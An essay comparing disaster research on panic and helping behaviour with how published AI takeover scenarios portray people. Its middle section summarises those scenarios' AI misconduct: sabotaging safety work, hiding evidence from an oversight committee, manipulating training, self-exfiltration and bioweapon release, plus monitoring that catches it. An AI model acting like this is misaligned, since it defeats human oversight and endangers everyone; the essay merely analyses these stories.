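# How people behave in disasters, and what AI catastrophe stories assume about them

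## What do disaster researchers study, and what do they mean by panic?

Disaster research is a branch of social science, most of it sociology, that studies how people, organisations and communities act before, during and after events such as earthquakes, floods, fires and explosions. Researchers visit the affected places and ask who heeded the warning, who stayed put and who dug out the neighbours. Over some seventy years they have mostly reported that people in danger stay level-headed and help one another. Writers of stories about catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) also have to decide how people will behave. Comparing their stories with the research requires some knowledge of the field's terms and history, because researchers gathered their evidence from particular kinds of events, and at first for a military purpose.

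### Origins in civil defence

A few sociologists wrote about disasters before anyone funded a research programme on them. Samuel Prince wrote his doctoral thesis on the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and Pitirim Sorokin published a largely speculative book on war, revolution, famine and pestilence in 1942. Nobody built on either, according to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*. Continuous work began only when the United States Army started to worry about how civilians would react to gas and atomic bombs. In 1947 David Dill, scientific director of the Army's Chemical Corps, warned that gas would demoralise more people through fright than it would kill or permanently injure, but he could find no useful research on the subject.

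In late October 1948 a layer of warm air trapped factory fumes over Donora, a mill town in Pennsylvania. Twenty people died and more than 7,000 fell ill. A Chemical Corps physician who investigated was interested in the people who had symptoms without having breathed the fumes directly. *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War*, by the historian Ghamari-Tabrizi, recounts how John Wood, chief of the Corps's Medical Division, then approached the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They met within days but concluded that it was already too late to interview the survivors, whose accounts would have grown unreliable by the time anyone could train interviewers. Wood instead asked NORC for a standing plan to send in a trained team immediately after the next disaster.

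NORC's planners assumed that all disasters share "constant elements", so researchers could learn something about war by studying tornadoes and factory explosions. Ghamari-Tabrizi calls this premise the Grand Analogy. Participants attacked it at once, at a conference that Wood convened in January 1950. Herbert Goldhamer of the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, pointed out that knowing how people behave does not give any agency the power to control them. Shirley Star, NORC's own lead researcher, conceded that no peacetime disaster would be like the ones in a war. She proposed studying a dozen or two peacetime disasters and using what they had in common to make guesses about war. The psychiatrist Calvin Drayer wanted everyone to stop comparing ideas and start fieldwork.

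NORC worked under Army contract from 1950 to 1954 and produced eight field studies, the largest on a tornado in Arkansas. According to the history blog Atomic Skies (2014), the team there, mostly graduate students in sociology, worked twelve-hour days for two weeks in and around the town of Judsonia and interviewed 423 people for an average of an hour and a half each. They asked when people had realised the tornado was coming, whether they had panicked, wept or prayed, and whether they now had nightmares. Back in Chicago, they coded the answers on punch cards.

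A committee of the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council continued this work from 1952 to 1962, but the analogy between peacetime disasters and war grew harder to defend. Hydrogen bombs and fallout raised the question of whether families could live for two weeks in a crowded shelter, a situation with no obvious peacetime counterpart. The committee's researchers looked at submarines, polar stations and prison camps. Harry Williams, who ran the programme, visited a submarine base and wrote that the differences made it impossible to extrapolate directly to shelters. Laboratory shelters could reproduce heat, crowding and bad food, but experimenters could not ethically make volunteers believe that their families were dead.

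The researchers' harshest critic was the novelist Philip Wylie, whose 1954 novel *Tomorrow!* shows people in a city crowd trampling each other to death as the sirens sound. Two years later he complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that studies of familiar calamities could not predict behaviour in an atomic attack. Three of the researchers replied heatedly that he refused even in principle to compare a tornado with a war. Wylie had no better evidence for his trampling crowd than they had for their calm one, but he was right that neither side had seen such an attack.

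In 1963 Enrico Quarantelli, who had been one of the Chicago graduate students, founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University with Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas. It moved to the University of Delaware in 1985. The founders kept the Chicago practice of getting to disaster sites quickly. *Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) refers to nearly 100 field studies in countries from Chile to Iran. The center's obituary, *Enrico L. Quarantelli, 1924-2017*, puts the total since then at about 700.

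How far the sponsors shaped the results is disputed. Controlling "panic reactions" headed the list of aims in NORC's plan, yet the researchers reported little panic to control, an unlikely finding if they were trying to please their sponsors. But civil defence officials had their own reasons to welcome news that Americans would cope, and critics at the time dismissed the optimistic findings as the product of federal money. Ghamari-Tabrizi rejects that charge and regards the work as ordinary mainstream social science of its day. The choice of what to study is a more lasting problem. The sponsors wanted to foresee and steer the public's reaction to a Soviet attack, so in the 1950s researchers picked sudden, destructive events confined to one place, which resembled their picture of an attack. Stehrenberger, in *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge*, shows that they kept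 this focus even when civilian funding grew, and that they paid much less attention to slow disasters such as epidemics. Seventy years of findings are therefore most informative about the first hours and days of a local disaster.

### How researchers collect evidence

The field's characteristic method is interviewing people soon after the event. A long interview can reveal the order in which someone noticed the danger, doubted it, asked a neighbour and finally moved. But interviews rely on memory, and only survivors can give them. Someone who shoved past a stranger may also prefer not to mention it. William Anderson, for a long time the field's only leading Black scholar, reported in 1970 that a researcher's race, real or supposed, also strongly affected what people would tell him.

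Surveys put the same questions to many people, which lets researchers estimate proportions. After a polio outbreak in Massachusetts in 1955, a team asked 326 mothers what they had understood of the health officials' advice. But a survey covers only what its designers thought to ask. Wood had this problem at the start, when a federal rule required him to get a questionnaire approved before anyone had seen the disaster. He complained that his plan had shrunk "largely to a poll-taking affair".

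Researchers also use fire service logs, hospital lists, official inquiries and newspaper reports. These records exist even when no research team arrived in time, but people wrote them for purposes other than research. Quarantelli and Dynes found that the press often reported "thousands" fleeing in response to hurricane warnings when systematic studies found no such flight.

Video from security cameras and phones is a newer source that does not depend on memory. It shows who ran, who stopped and who turned back to help, but not what the people running had heard or believed. Most of what happens in a disaster is also not filmed.

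All of these methods are also limited by where they are used, since most studies come from developed countries while most disasters strike developing ones. *Disaster Research* lists some patterns that seem to hold everywhere, such as helpful behaviour being more common than antisocial behaviour, and others that vary. For example, individual volunteers turn up at almost every American disaster but very rarely in Japan.

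### Emergency, disaster and catastrophe

Disaster researchers use "emergency", "disaster" and "catastrophe" for different situations, though in ordinary speech the words differ mainly in how strong they sound. The standard account is Quarantelli's *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000).

An emergency is an event that local services handle with their normal routines, such as a road accident. In a disaster those routines fail. Organisations have to work with strangers, give up some of their independence and lower or change their standards. A hospital, for example, may give each patient less care so that it can treat more people. After one large fire in Canada, a researcher counted 346 organisations on the scene. But a disaster leaves most of the surrounding society intact. Quarantelli's example is the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which killed thousands of people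 but destroyed less than two per cent of the city's housing. Life in many neighbouring districts went on almost as normal.

A catastrophe strikes most of a community and its helpers at once. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, so people could not move in with relatives nearby, as disaster victims usually do. Police stations and clinics may be wrecked too, and the next town, which would normally send help, needs help itself. The scale of a loss depends on what a place had before, so fifty ruined homes may not amount to a disaster in a metropolis but are a catastrophe for a village.

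Quarantelli thought that behaviour differs more between disasters and catastrophes as one moves from individuals up to governments. He argued that individuals seldom panic in either, while organisations do markedly worse in a catastrophe. In 2000 he added that looting would be as rare in catastrophes as in disasters, but he had to amend this after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, written for the Social Science Research Council, he granted that some looting had occurred but maintained that helpful behaviour was by far the norm. He also noted that few scholars had tried to describe catastrophes, so there is much less evidence about them than about disasters.

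These terms leave open how to classify intentional harm. Most researchers don't count riots, wars and terrorist attacks as disasters, because someone is trying to make things worse, unlike in a flood. They distinguish "consensus" crises, in which everyone involved wants the damage to stop, from "conflict" crises, in which someone does not.

Writing about AI risk has its own terms, and it covers both consensus crises and conflicts. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. A takeover scenario is a written account of how a misaligned AI might gain lasting power over humanity. An AI failure would look like a consensus crisis if no system worked against the people trying to fix it. In a takeover scenario the AI is an opponent, so the story belongs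 with the conflicts that most disaster researchers set aside.

### What "panic" means

People use the word for at least three things, and much of the quarrel over whether panic is common comes from sliding between them.

One meaning of "panic" is a feeling. Someone who says "I panicked" often means only that she was terrified and her heart raced. Psychiatrists have a stricter version, the panic attack. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, cites a figure of about 1.7 per cent of Americans who have one in a given year. *Disaster Research* describes victims as usually very frightened, and disaster researchers have never claimed that fear is rare.

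Panic flight is headlong escape driven by fear, in which people drop their ordinary ties and ignore what their flight does to others. Quarantelli and Dynes distinguish it from ordinary flight, in which people leave, perhaps very fast, while still acting as parents, spouses and neighbours. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965 and families had to get out suddenly, their flight was sensible and ordinary, and 92 per cent of family members left together. Panic flight occurs only under unusual conditions, above all when people believe they are about to be trapped.

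Newspapers use "panic" loosely for almost any hurried behaviour by many people at once, including buying groceries and selling shares. Sociologists have used the word this way too. When stock markets crashed in 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Panic Experts Take Stock of the Markets* quoted the sociologist Neil Smelser, who thought a panic was beginning. But someone who sells shares in a crash is not fleeing physical danger or abandoning anyone, and may well be right to sell.

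When disaster researchers write that panic is rare, they mean panic flight. The sociologist Clarke (2002) reported that five decades of research on floods, earthquakes and tornadoes had found that "people rarely lose control." Field teams reached that conclusion by asking what people did in physical danger. A woman who is terrified but carries her child down a smoky staircase is consistent with it. An emptied supermarket doesn't contradict it either, because the finding is about physical danger. For the same reason, it doesn't show that shoppers, depositors or investors will stay calm in a crisis that reaches them through prices and screens.

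Panic may seem rare in disaster research partly because researchers define it narrowly. The fire service association CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations* lists several definitions, which would not all cover the same people. Goldenson's definition requires terror, confusion and irrational behaviour, while Johnson's requires selfish competition that social constraints no longer check. A bewildered guest who runs back and forth along a hotel corridor, harming no one, might be panicking under Goldenson's definition but not Johnson's.

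Hindsight also distorts what people call panic. *Understanding Mass Panic* (Mawson, 2005) observes that people usually make this judgement afterwards, especially when many have died, so the same rush for a door can count as a quick escape or as panic depending on whether the door was locked. Quarantelli and Dynes's test has the advantage that an interviewer can check it by asking survivors whom they left with and whether they went back for anyone.

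## What do AI catastrophe stories say people will do?

In five of the best-known recent AI takeover stories, published by AI researchers and forecasters between early 2025 and July 2026, people mostly notice that something is wrong and often organise to deal with it. They lose anyway, for reasons that vary a good deal from story to story. The best-known recent stories contain very few stampedes like the one in Wylie's *Tomorrow!* or leaders too frightened to act, though someone who comes to them from disaster research might expect either.

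### Alarm that fades

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the most detailed of the five. It is a month-by-month forecast in the form of a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps build the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops to check its AI, and people stay in control.

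AI 2027 has the public dislike AI from early on. In late 2026, when many people fear for their jobs, 10,000 protest in Washington. By July 2027, 60 per cent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 per cent approve, although one in ten considers an AI a close friend. But hardly anyone outside the company and a small circle of officials knows what its newest systems can do. Most people, including politicians and academics, underestimate the pace of progress, partly because an accurate description would sound like science fiction.

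The first evidence against OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-4, appears in September 2027. Agent-3, the older system that monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been quietly sabotaging them. Tools that read its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover where it has no reason to have them. When OpenBrain's human researchers learn of this, they circulate a memo. The safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4, and in October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*.

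People react more actively in this story than in any of the other four. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments hold summits to demand a pause. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which hears the worried researchers' case but votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

So far the researchers have lost an argument, and nobody has panicked or frozen. Their evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and the ways of holding China back (a last-minute treaty, or strikes on its AI project) look extreme to the people in the meeting. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place.

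After that people gradually stop being alarmed. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 knows what evidence would frighten the committee and makes sure none appears. When China's leader offers large concessions in November in return for a pause, most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask why anyone would stop while winning, and the President agrees. By December senior officials spend hours a day talking to Agent-5. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but others remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, floods of disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which people had any real chance of keeping control.

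Life then gets better for a while. In 2028 people who lose their jobs receive generous support, and many of them go to build factories under the AI's direction. People laugh at those who had predicted disaster. By 2029 everybody knows that the AIs could overpower them, but they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without trouble. According to a passing remark in the story, most people would not resist even if the AIs did turn on them, because the AIs have captured the political institutions. Anyone still unhappy can post angry messages or enjoy the astonishing new entertainment, and most choose the latter.

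In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen bioweapons that spread unnoticed, then sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, including submarine crews and people in bunkers.

A disaster researcher can compare almost nothing in the attack itself with real disasters, because no one has time to dig out a neighbour. People's actions matter two and a half years earlier, and most of them take place in meetings.

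In *AI 2027*, officials come to rely on Agent-5 because its advice is excellent. It also does ordinary lobbying extremely well. According to a note on persuasion, the scenario deliberately avoids a machine that can talk anyone into anything, and the plot would hold up even if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. Eli Lifland, a co-author, added another motive in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said people who watch others get far more done with an AI will feel they have to use it too. Whether real people would drop their guard like this against an AI that plans is disputed.

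AI 2027 seems to assume that people can organise effective resistance, since its AIs are careful not to provoke it. Agent-4 never tries to break out of OpenBrain's data centres. Lifland explains that an escaped AI would have far less computing power than the AIs still inside the companies, and that the more widely it spread, the likelier someone would be to notice, which would "make people rally against you". By December 2027 Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. It would have little reason to wait if the scenario assumed that people fall apart in a crisis.

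In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two members changing their minds make the difference between extinction and survival. AI 2027 attributes the change to the members' own fear of the AI and to immense public pressure. The public is divided, with some people wanting AI shut down, some wanting to race faster, and some blaming the government for everything, but the pressure still helps change the vote. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question copies of Agent-4 that can no longer coordinate their answers. The copies contradict each other, and the company shuts the system down. Lifland agreed in the interview that humanity needs more luck in this ending than it should count on, and AI 2027 treats the race ending as more likely.

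### Help from the attacker

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, and tells the story of an AI called Sable. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, outlines the story in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Sable develops a wish to escape and take over, and manipulates its own training to strengthen that wish. It smuggles out copies of itself and then creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give Sable computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to make itself more intelligent, and eventually its robots or nanotechnology leave the Earth uninhabitable.

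The plague looks like a consensus crisis, since everyone agrees that it is bad, and people respond as disaster research suggests they would, by pooling their efforts. They have only one fact wrong, which is that they don't realize their most capable helper, Sable, made the virus. Their cooperation therefore serves Sable's plan. People who fled in terror or fought over medicine would probably have been less useful to Sable than people who went calmly to their laboratories and asked for help.

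Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) also includes a plague. Lifland brought the story up while discussing what an escaped AI could do if it could not yet survive without people. As he remembered the plot, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills a great many people, then gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. The AI would not have to deceive anyone for this to work. A government that knew exactly who it was dealing with might still accept, since refusing would leave its own citizens unprotected while neighbouring countries took the offer. Governments might do better if they all refused, but each has a strong reason to accept. The plan's weakness is that the AI still depends on people to help it.

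People can also misread who is behind an attack. Lifland mentioned a scenario by Steven Veld in which an AI arranges its own escape and makes it look as if China stole it. In *AI 2027*, China actually steals a model, and Washington responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent. An official who could not tell the two cases apart would blame China in both, and in Veld's scenario the AI would be free to carry on.

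### Catastrophe without a villain

Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability and more on believable companies and government offices. But he guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause is more likely to be a "hot mess" than either kind of takeover. In a hot mess, several problems that each fall short of catastrophe together produce one. He compares this to the First World War, which no country involved meant to become a four-year global conflict.

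His sample version begins with job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public opinion sours, and data centre construction slows. Computing power becomes scarce, companies keep it for their richest customers, and inequality widens. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government "panics" and bars all new models from general release. From then on, only the companies and national security agencies have the most advanced AI, and the public hears of it through rumours and occasional accidents. China stops sharing its models openly and starts a secret programme. Each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

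An AI safety researcher told a similar story in early 2025, using a powder keg as the central image. In it, almost everyone can see trouble coming. AI systems regularly deceive their developers or try to switch off their own safeguards. People keep using even the ones that get caught because they are very good at writing code. A few failures cost lives, and the companies compare these to accidents with self-driving cars. The median citizen dislikes AI, mostly because of jobs, but no strong movement forms. Later, as the systems approach superhuman ability, people become as aware of the danger as they were at the height of the Cold War. By then, only the staff of the AI companies and some people in government and the military can do anything about it. Everyone else feels like a bystander, and because AI is changing so many things at once, their anger never leads to a single shared demand.

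Influential people see the danger too. Executives know they are in a race, and each can name a competitor, another country or the military that would carry on if they stopped. No government has a plan for taking charge. Something then triggers the catastrophe, though the author does not claim to know what.

### Who panics, and who freezes

The table compares the five plots. A dash means the behaviour plays no part in the plot. For Sable and for Clymer's story, it means the behaviour plays no part in the plot as Barak and Lifland outline it.

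| Story | Panic | Paralysis | Ignorance | Dependence on the AI | Cooperation | Organised resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Alarm among AI safety advocates; no flight | Resignation by 2029 | Most people, until the leak; officials again afterwards | Near total from 2028 | Workers build the AI's factories | Protests, leak, subpoenas, calls for a pause; fails by 6–4 |
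| Sable | Desperation for a cure; no flight | – | Of who made the virus | Decisive | With the AI, against the plague | – |
| Clymer | – | – | – | For vaccines | Countries that agree to help the AI | – |
| Powder keg | – | Bystanders without influence; governments without a plan | Little | Too useful to give up | Rivals cannot agree to stop | Too scattered to count |
| Barak's hot mess | The government, after an attack | – | Of what the secret models can do | By the military and the AI companies | Breaks down between the US and China | Backlash slows data centres |

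Panic flight appears nowhere in the table. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes the AI safety community as panicking in July 2027, but this means its members are alarmed and saying so. A footnote to the October scenes describes officials who are frightened but won't admit it, and who all agree that they must not panic.

Barak's government comes closest to panic, but only in the newspaper sense of making a big decision in a hurry. He ends his essay by warning against sudden moves in either direction, whether from fear of the models or eagerness to beat China. Disaster researchers use the term "elite panic" for cases where officials fear public disorder and so withhold information or use force when there is little disorder to control. The term does not quite fit Barak's officials, who fear the technology and also want its computing power for themselves, though the public still ends up knowing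 less than before.

The charge of paralysis has more truth to it. People in *AI 2027* give up resisting, and those in the powder-keg story never properly start, but fear isn't what stops them. In 2029, the people in *AI 2027* are comfortable and entertained, and they have no institution through which to object. Those in the powder-keg story have too little power and too many grievances. The governments are slow for other reasons. Barak points out that governments acted quickly on COVID-19 and slowly on climate change, and he worries that AI might resemble climate change, staying diffuse and politically contested until it suddenly gets worse.

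In both of those stories, and in Barak's, governments and companies are the main problem, which fits Quarantelli's view that organisations cope worse than individuals in a catastrophe. The similarity is limited, though, because the organisations he described failed when a storm had wrecked their buildings and scattered their staff. OpenBrain and the White House have the resources they need, but they keep going because their concern about China outweighs any reason to stop.

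Ordinary people hardly appear in *AI 2027* except as percentages in polls, a crowd of 10,000, workers in the new factories and, finally, the dead. No one looks after a neighbour who has lost a job, or asks a sister whether the news is true. Disaster researchers have mostly studied this kind of behaviour, and the scenario neither contradicts nor uses their findings.

Hollywood disaster films often show screaming crowds, which the AI stories leave out. Quarantelli wrote about disaster films in 1980, and Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Catastrophe in Reel Life versus Real Life* (2000) that such films keep disaster myths alive, meaning widespread beliefs about disasters that field research does not support. Some of the AI stories do share another stock character with the films, the expert whose warnings are ignored. In *Jaws*, the mayor keeps the beaches open against the police chief's advice.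 OpenBrain's safety team keeps sending urgent memos to managers who already have a pile of them. In the film, though, the shark soon returns and proves the police chief right while people are still alive to act on his warning.

### What the authors want from their stories

How seriously to take a scene depends on what its author meant by it. *One Extinction Scenario*, a page of online notes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, states that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". They tell a story because it can move readers where dry argument does not. Each turn in the plot may be plausible, they write, but any one path becomes very unlikely after a handful of turns, and they claim only that many paths lead to the same end. If a critic showed that people would never hand their computers to Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that there are other paths. This makes the human behaviour in their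 story hard to argue with and not very informative.

Barak described several bad futures together because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few trusted parties may hinder terrorists, but it also concentrates power. He calls himself an optimist and thinks things will more likely than not go well. The powder-keg story is its author's median guess at how a catastrophe would come about, not his forecast of what will happen overall. He finds it unsatisfying because it offers no single problem to work on.

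*AI 2027* commits to much more. It aims for predictive accuracy, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as a game, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Lifland, a co-author, told the interviewer that people talked loosely about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and that a concrete story gives others something to correct. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. The mass death in 2030 is therefore a less firm part of the scenario than the loss of control in 2027.

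A few weeks after publishing the story, the AI Futures Project replied to critics in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The team defended its view that the public response to AI systems able to hack on their own would be limited. It expected only 4 per cent of Americans to name AI in 2027 when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. It argued that companies will keep the most frightening abilities secret, and that the Gallup figure barely moves even for things that worry many people. Climate change, for example, had scored 1 per cent the month before. The 4 per cent forecast fits the story's 20 per cent only if it describes the months before the leak. On that reading, the team expects people to be calm because they have not been told, and to react strongly once they are.

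Critics disagree about whether the scenario's public reacts too little or too much. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team underestimated how angry people would be about autonomous hackers. Max Harms, who liked the scenario on the whole, doubted that the public would take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. Anton Leicht argued that a backlash would be one of several things that would naturally slow progress. The AI Futures Project accepted that such obstacles are real, but replied that most of the decisive work would happen out of public view, in about a year, before the public had much to react to.

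The authors' method also leaves unrest out of the scenario. They mostly wrote down what seemed most likely at each step, so an event with a 30 per cent chance does not appear, however much it would matter. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project gave the examples of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with an illustrative chance of 30 per cent. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Lifland conceded that the team had probably included too few surprising events. A reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative in which all three shocks happen, including protests, and together delay the explosive phase of AI progress into the next decade.

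## How often do people panic or freeze in disasters?

The AI stories leave out panic flight, and most field evidence suggests that they are right to. But it is hard to say how rare panic flight is, because few investigators have counted how many people in a burning building or on a sinking ship fled, fought, froze or dawdled, and the existing counts don't all agree.

### When panic flight becomes likely

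Quarantelli did much to discredit the idea of mass panic, but he accepted that panic flight happens. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993), he described the conditions that produce it. People must see a sudden, direct threat to their lives in a small space, and believe that they can still escape by their own efforts and that nobody around them can help. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) gives nearly the same list and adds that the way out must seem to be closing fast.

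The closing exit is the least obvious of these conditions. According to Auf der Heide, people who can see no way out, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic. People with a clear way out leave. Panic flight occurs between these extremes, when people may survive if they move now but may not if they wait.

Most disasters lack at least one of the conditions for panic. People usually have a day or more of warning before a hurricane, and they can leave by many roads. An earthquake is sudden, but the shaking usually stops before anyone can run far, and survivors then have open streets and neighbours around them. Quarantelli thought panic was more likely in a nightclub or hotel fire, but even there he expected it to be brief and involve few people.

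Most of the Disaster Research Center's field studies covered events that, by Quarantelli's own account, seldom meet the conditions for panic. The studies support his claim that panic is rare in disasters, but they are weak evidence about whether people panic in a crowded room with one door.

Building fires are a better test. Auf der Heide cites a study by P. G. Wood, who collected interviews and questionnaires from more than 2,000 people caught in 952 fires. Most tried to get out, fight the fire or raise the alarm. About 5 per cent did something that increased their own risk, and Wood found no sign of irrational, antisocial behaviour. However, just over half of the fires were in houses, where people know the way out and are usually with family.

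One small case suggests that panic is sometimes more common. A researcher named D. D. Smith was in the Tower of London on 17 July 1974 when a terrorist bomb exploded in the room he was visiting. According to Aguirre's summary of what Smith saw and what survivors later told him, 20 of the 80 people in the room panicked and another 20 acted in a confused way. The room met most of Quarantelli's conditions, and a quarter is far more than "almost never". But the figure depends heavily on Smith's judgement of what counted as panic, and he also saw families and friends signal to one another when to stop dashing for the door.

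### The World Trade Center

The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 endangered far more people, and three research teams studied how they got out. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) reports that 87 per cent of occupants left the two towers in under two hours. The team recruited people through the buildings' security-badge list and a city health registry, and 1,444 evacuees completed a 95-item questionnaire. The team asked when they had noticed something wrong, decided to leave and started moving, and gave them a printed timeline of the morning to help their memory.

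NIST, the US government's standards institute, interviewed 803 survivors by telephone and 225 face to face, and ran five focus groups. In a companion report, NIST (2005) analysed 745 published accounts by 435 survivors.

People on the stairs stayed in single file and did not talk or cut in, according to an analysis of newspaper accounts that Aguirre cites. They passed information and supplies up and down the line. Survivors of the 2005 London bombings also described strangers helping one another.

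If anything, people were slow to leave. *Time* magazine's *How to Get Out Alive* (2005), drawing on NIST's interviews with nearly 900 survivors, reported that they waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, though the times varied enormously. At least 70 per cent spoke to someone else first. Newsday's *What delayed people from leaving the Twin Towers* lists what Gershon's 1,444 respondents did before leaving: 40 per cent gathered their belongings, 33 per cent looked for a friend or co-worker, 18 per cent made phone calls, 8 per cent shut down a computer, 3 per cent changed their shoes and 1 per cent asked for permission to leave.

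Some of this delay was understandable. Minutes before the second plane hit the south tower, people there heard an announcement that their building was secure. Only 20 per cent of Gershon's respondents knew the right response to the alarm, even though the towers had been bombed in 1993. Firefighters who swept the buildings after that bombing found people still at their desks six hours after the order to leave.

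About half of the evacuees in one survey did not leave the area straight away once they reached the street. Of these, 73 per cent had stopped to see what was happening or to get information or help, and 53 per cent had stopped to look for friends or co-workers, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study* (2011).

All of this evidence comes from people who survived. Nobody could interview those above the impact in the north tower, where the plane had cut every stairway. Most of the survivors came from lower floors, where the stairs stayed open, so they were in danger but had a way out. Their calm is good evidence of how people behave when they can see a way down, but much weaker evidence of how they behave when they can't.

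### A fire and a crush

The Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, came closer to meeting all the conditions when it burned in May 1977. The fire killed 164 patrons. British newspapers blamed the crowd, and one ran the headline "Panic Kills 300". Nearly all the victims were in the Cabaret Room, where people were the last to hear about the fire. The comedians on stage carried on after the announcement, so many people didn't take it seriously. According to Auf der Heide, the room held about three times as many people as its exits could handle.

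Investigators from the National Fire Protection Association found no widespread panic. The staff had no fire training, but they tried to put the fire out, led patrons to the doors and went back in for others. In a later survey, 76 per cent of patrons said that staff had helped them get out. There was little shoving, and one witness called it "a constructive shove" to make people move faster. The investigators found no sign that anyone had died from trampling.

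The sociologist Norris Johnson, working with William Feinberg, studied how 1,215 patrons tried to leave the Cabaret Room. Some doors were locked, and people who reached them had to turn back into the crowd behind. There, as the theory predicts, some people pushed, yelled and jumped over tables. Most still left in an orderly way, and helping was more common than fighting. Quarantelli's conditions seem to have predicted fairly well where people would start to behave this way, but he seems to have overestimated how completely they would abandon their ties to others.

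Those ties could be deadly. Some patrons went back into the burning building for relatives. Feinberg and Johnson found that the larger a group was, the more likely its members were to die, with a correlation of 0.79. Aguirre and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.86, for the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 of the 465 people inside. When the fire started, many women were waiting near the stage while the men they had come with were at the bar. They moved towards each other through thick smoke instead of going to the nearest exits. People who had come alone had the lowest death rate.

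Researchers have not agreed on why group size matters so much, but one likely reason is that people search for missing companions. Survivors of the Station fire said that people around them had panicked but that they themselves had not. A state medical official told Aguirre that the bodies had none of the marks from blows that one would expect if people had fought their way to the doors.

Johnson also studied a crush in which nobody was fleeing. On 3 December 1979, eleven young people died outside a Cincinnati arena before a concert by The Who. Thousands of fans without assigned seats had been waiting. When staff opened a few of the doors, the crowd surged forward and some people fell. Those further back could not see this and kept pressing. Newspapers called it a stampede.

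In *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (1987), Johnson examined statements that people in the crowd had given to the police and found very little of the ruthless competition that a panic should produce. Many people described strangers trying to lift those who had fallen. Like researchers' interviews, these statements probably understate the worst behaviour. The crowd was also pressing towards a concert, not away from a danger, so it could not have shown panic flight. But the statements do count against the wider belief that people in a crush turn on the weakest.

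### Who gets off a sinking ship

Sinking ships meet Quarantelli's conditions well, because people can see the boats leaving. Unlike most disasters, they also leave a list of who was on board and who lived. The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler used such lists in *Interaction of Natural Survival Instincts and Internalized Social Norms* (2010) to compare two British liners. The *Titanic* hit an iceberg in 1912 and took two hours and forty minutes to sink. The *Lusitania* sank 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915.

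On the *Titanic*, women were about 50 percentage points more likely to survive than men with similar characteristics. Children and first-class passengers also had an advantage. On the *Lusitania*, women and children had no such advantage, first-class passengers did somewhat worse than those in third class, and people between 16 and 35 did best. Economists who compared the two sinkings concluded that people first act on an impulse to save themselves, then return to social rules if there is time.

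This is the most direct challenge to the claim that people stay considerate under threat, but it compares only two ships. The *Lusitania* leaned so steeply that the crew could launch few of its lifeboats, and many people ended up in the sea. Young, fit adults would have survived more often in the water even if nobody had pushed anyone aside. On the *Titanic*, officers decided who got into the boats, so the passengers' own good manners can explain only part of the pattern.

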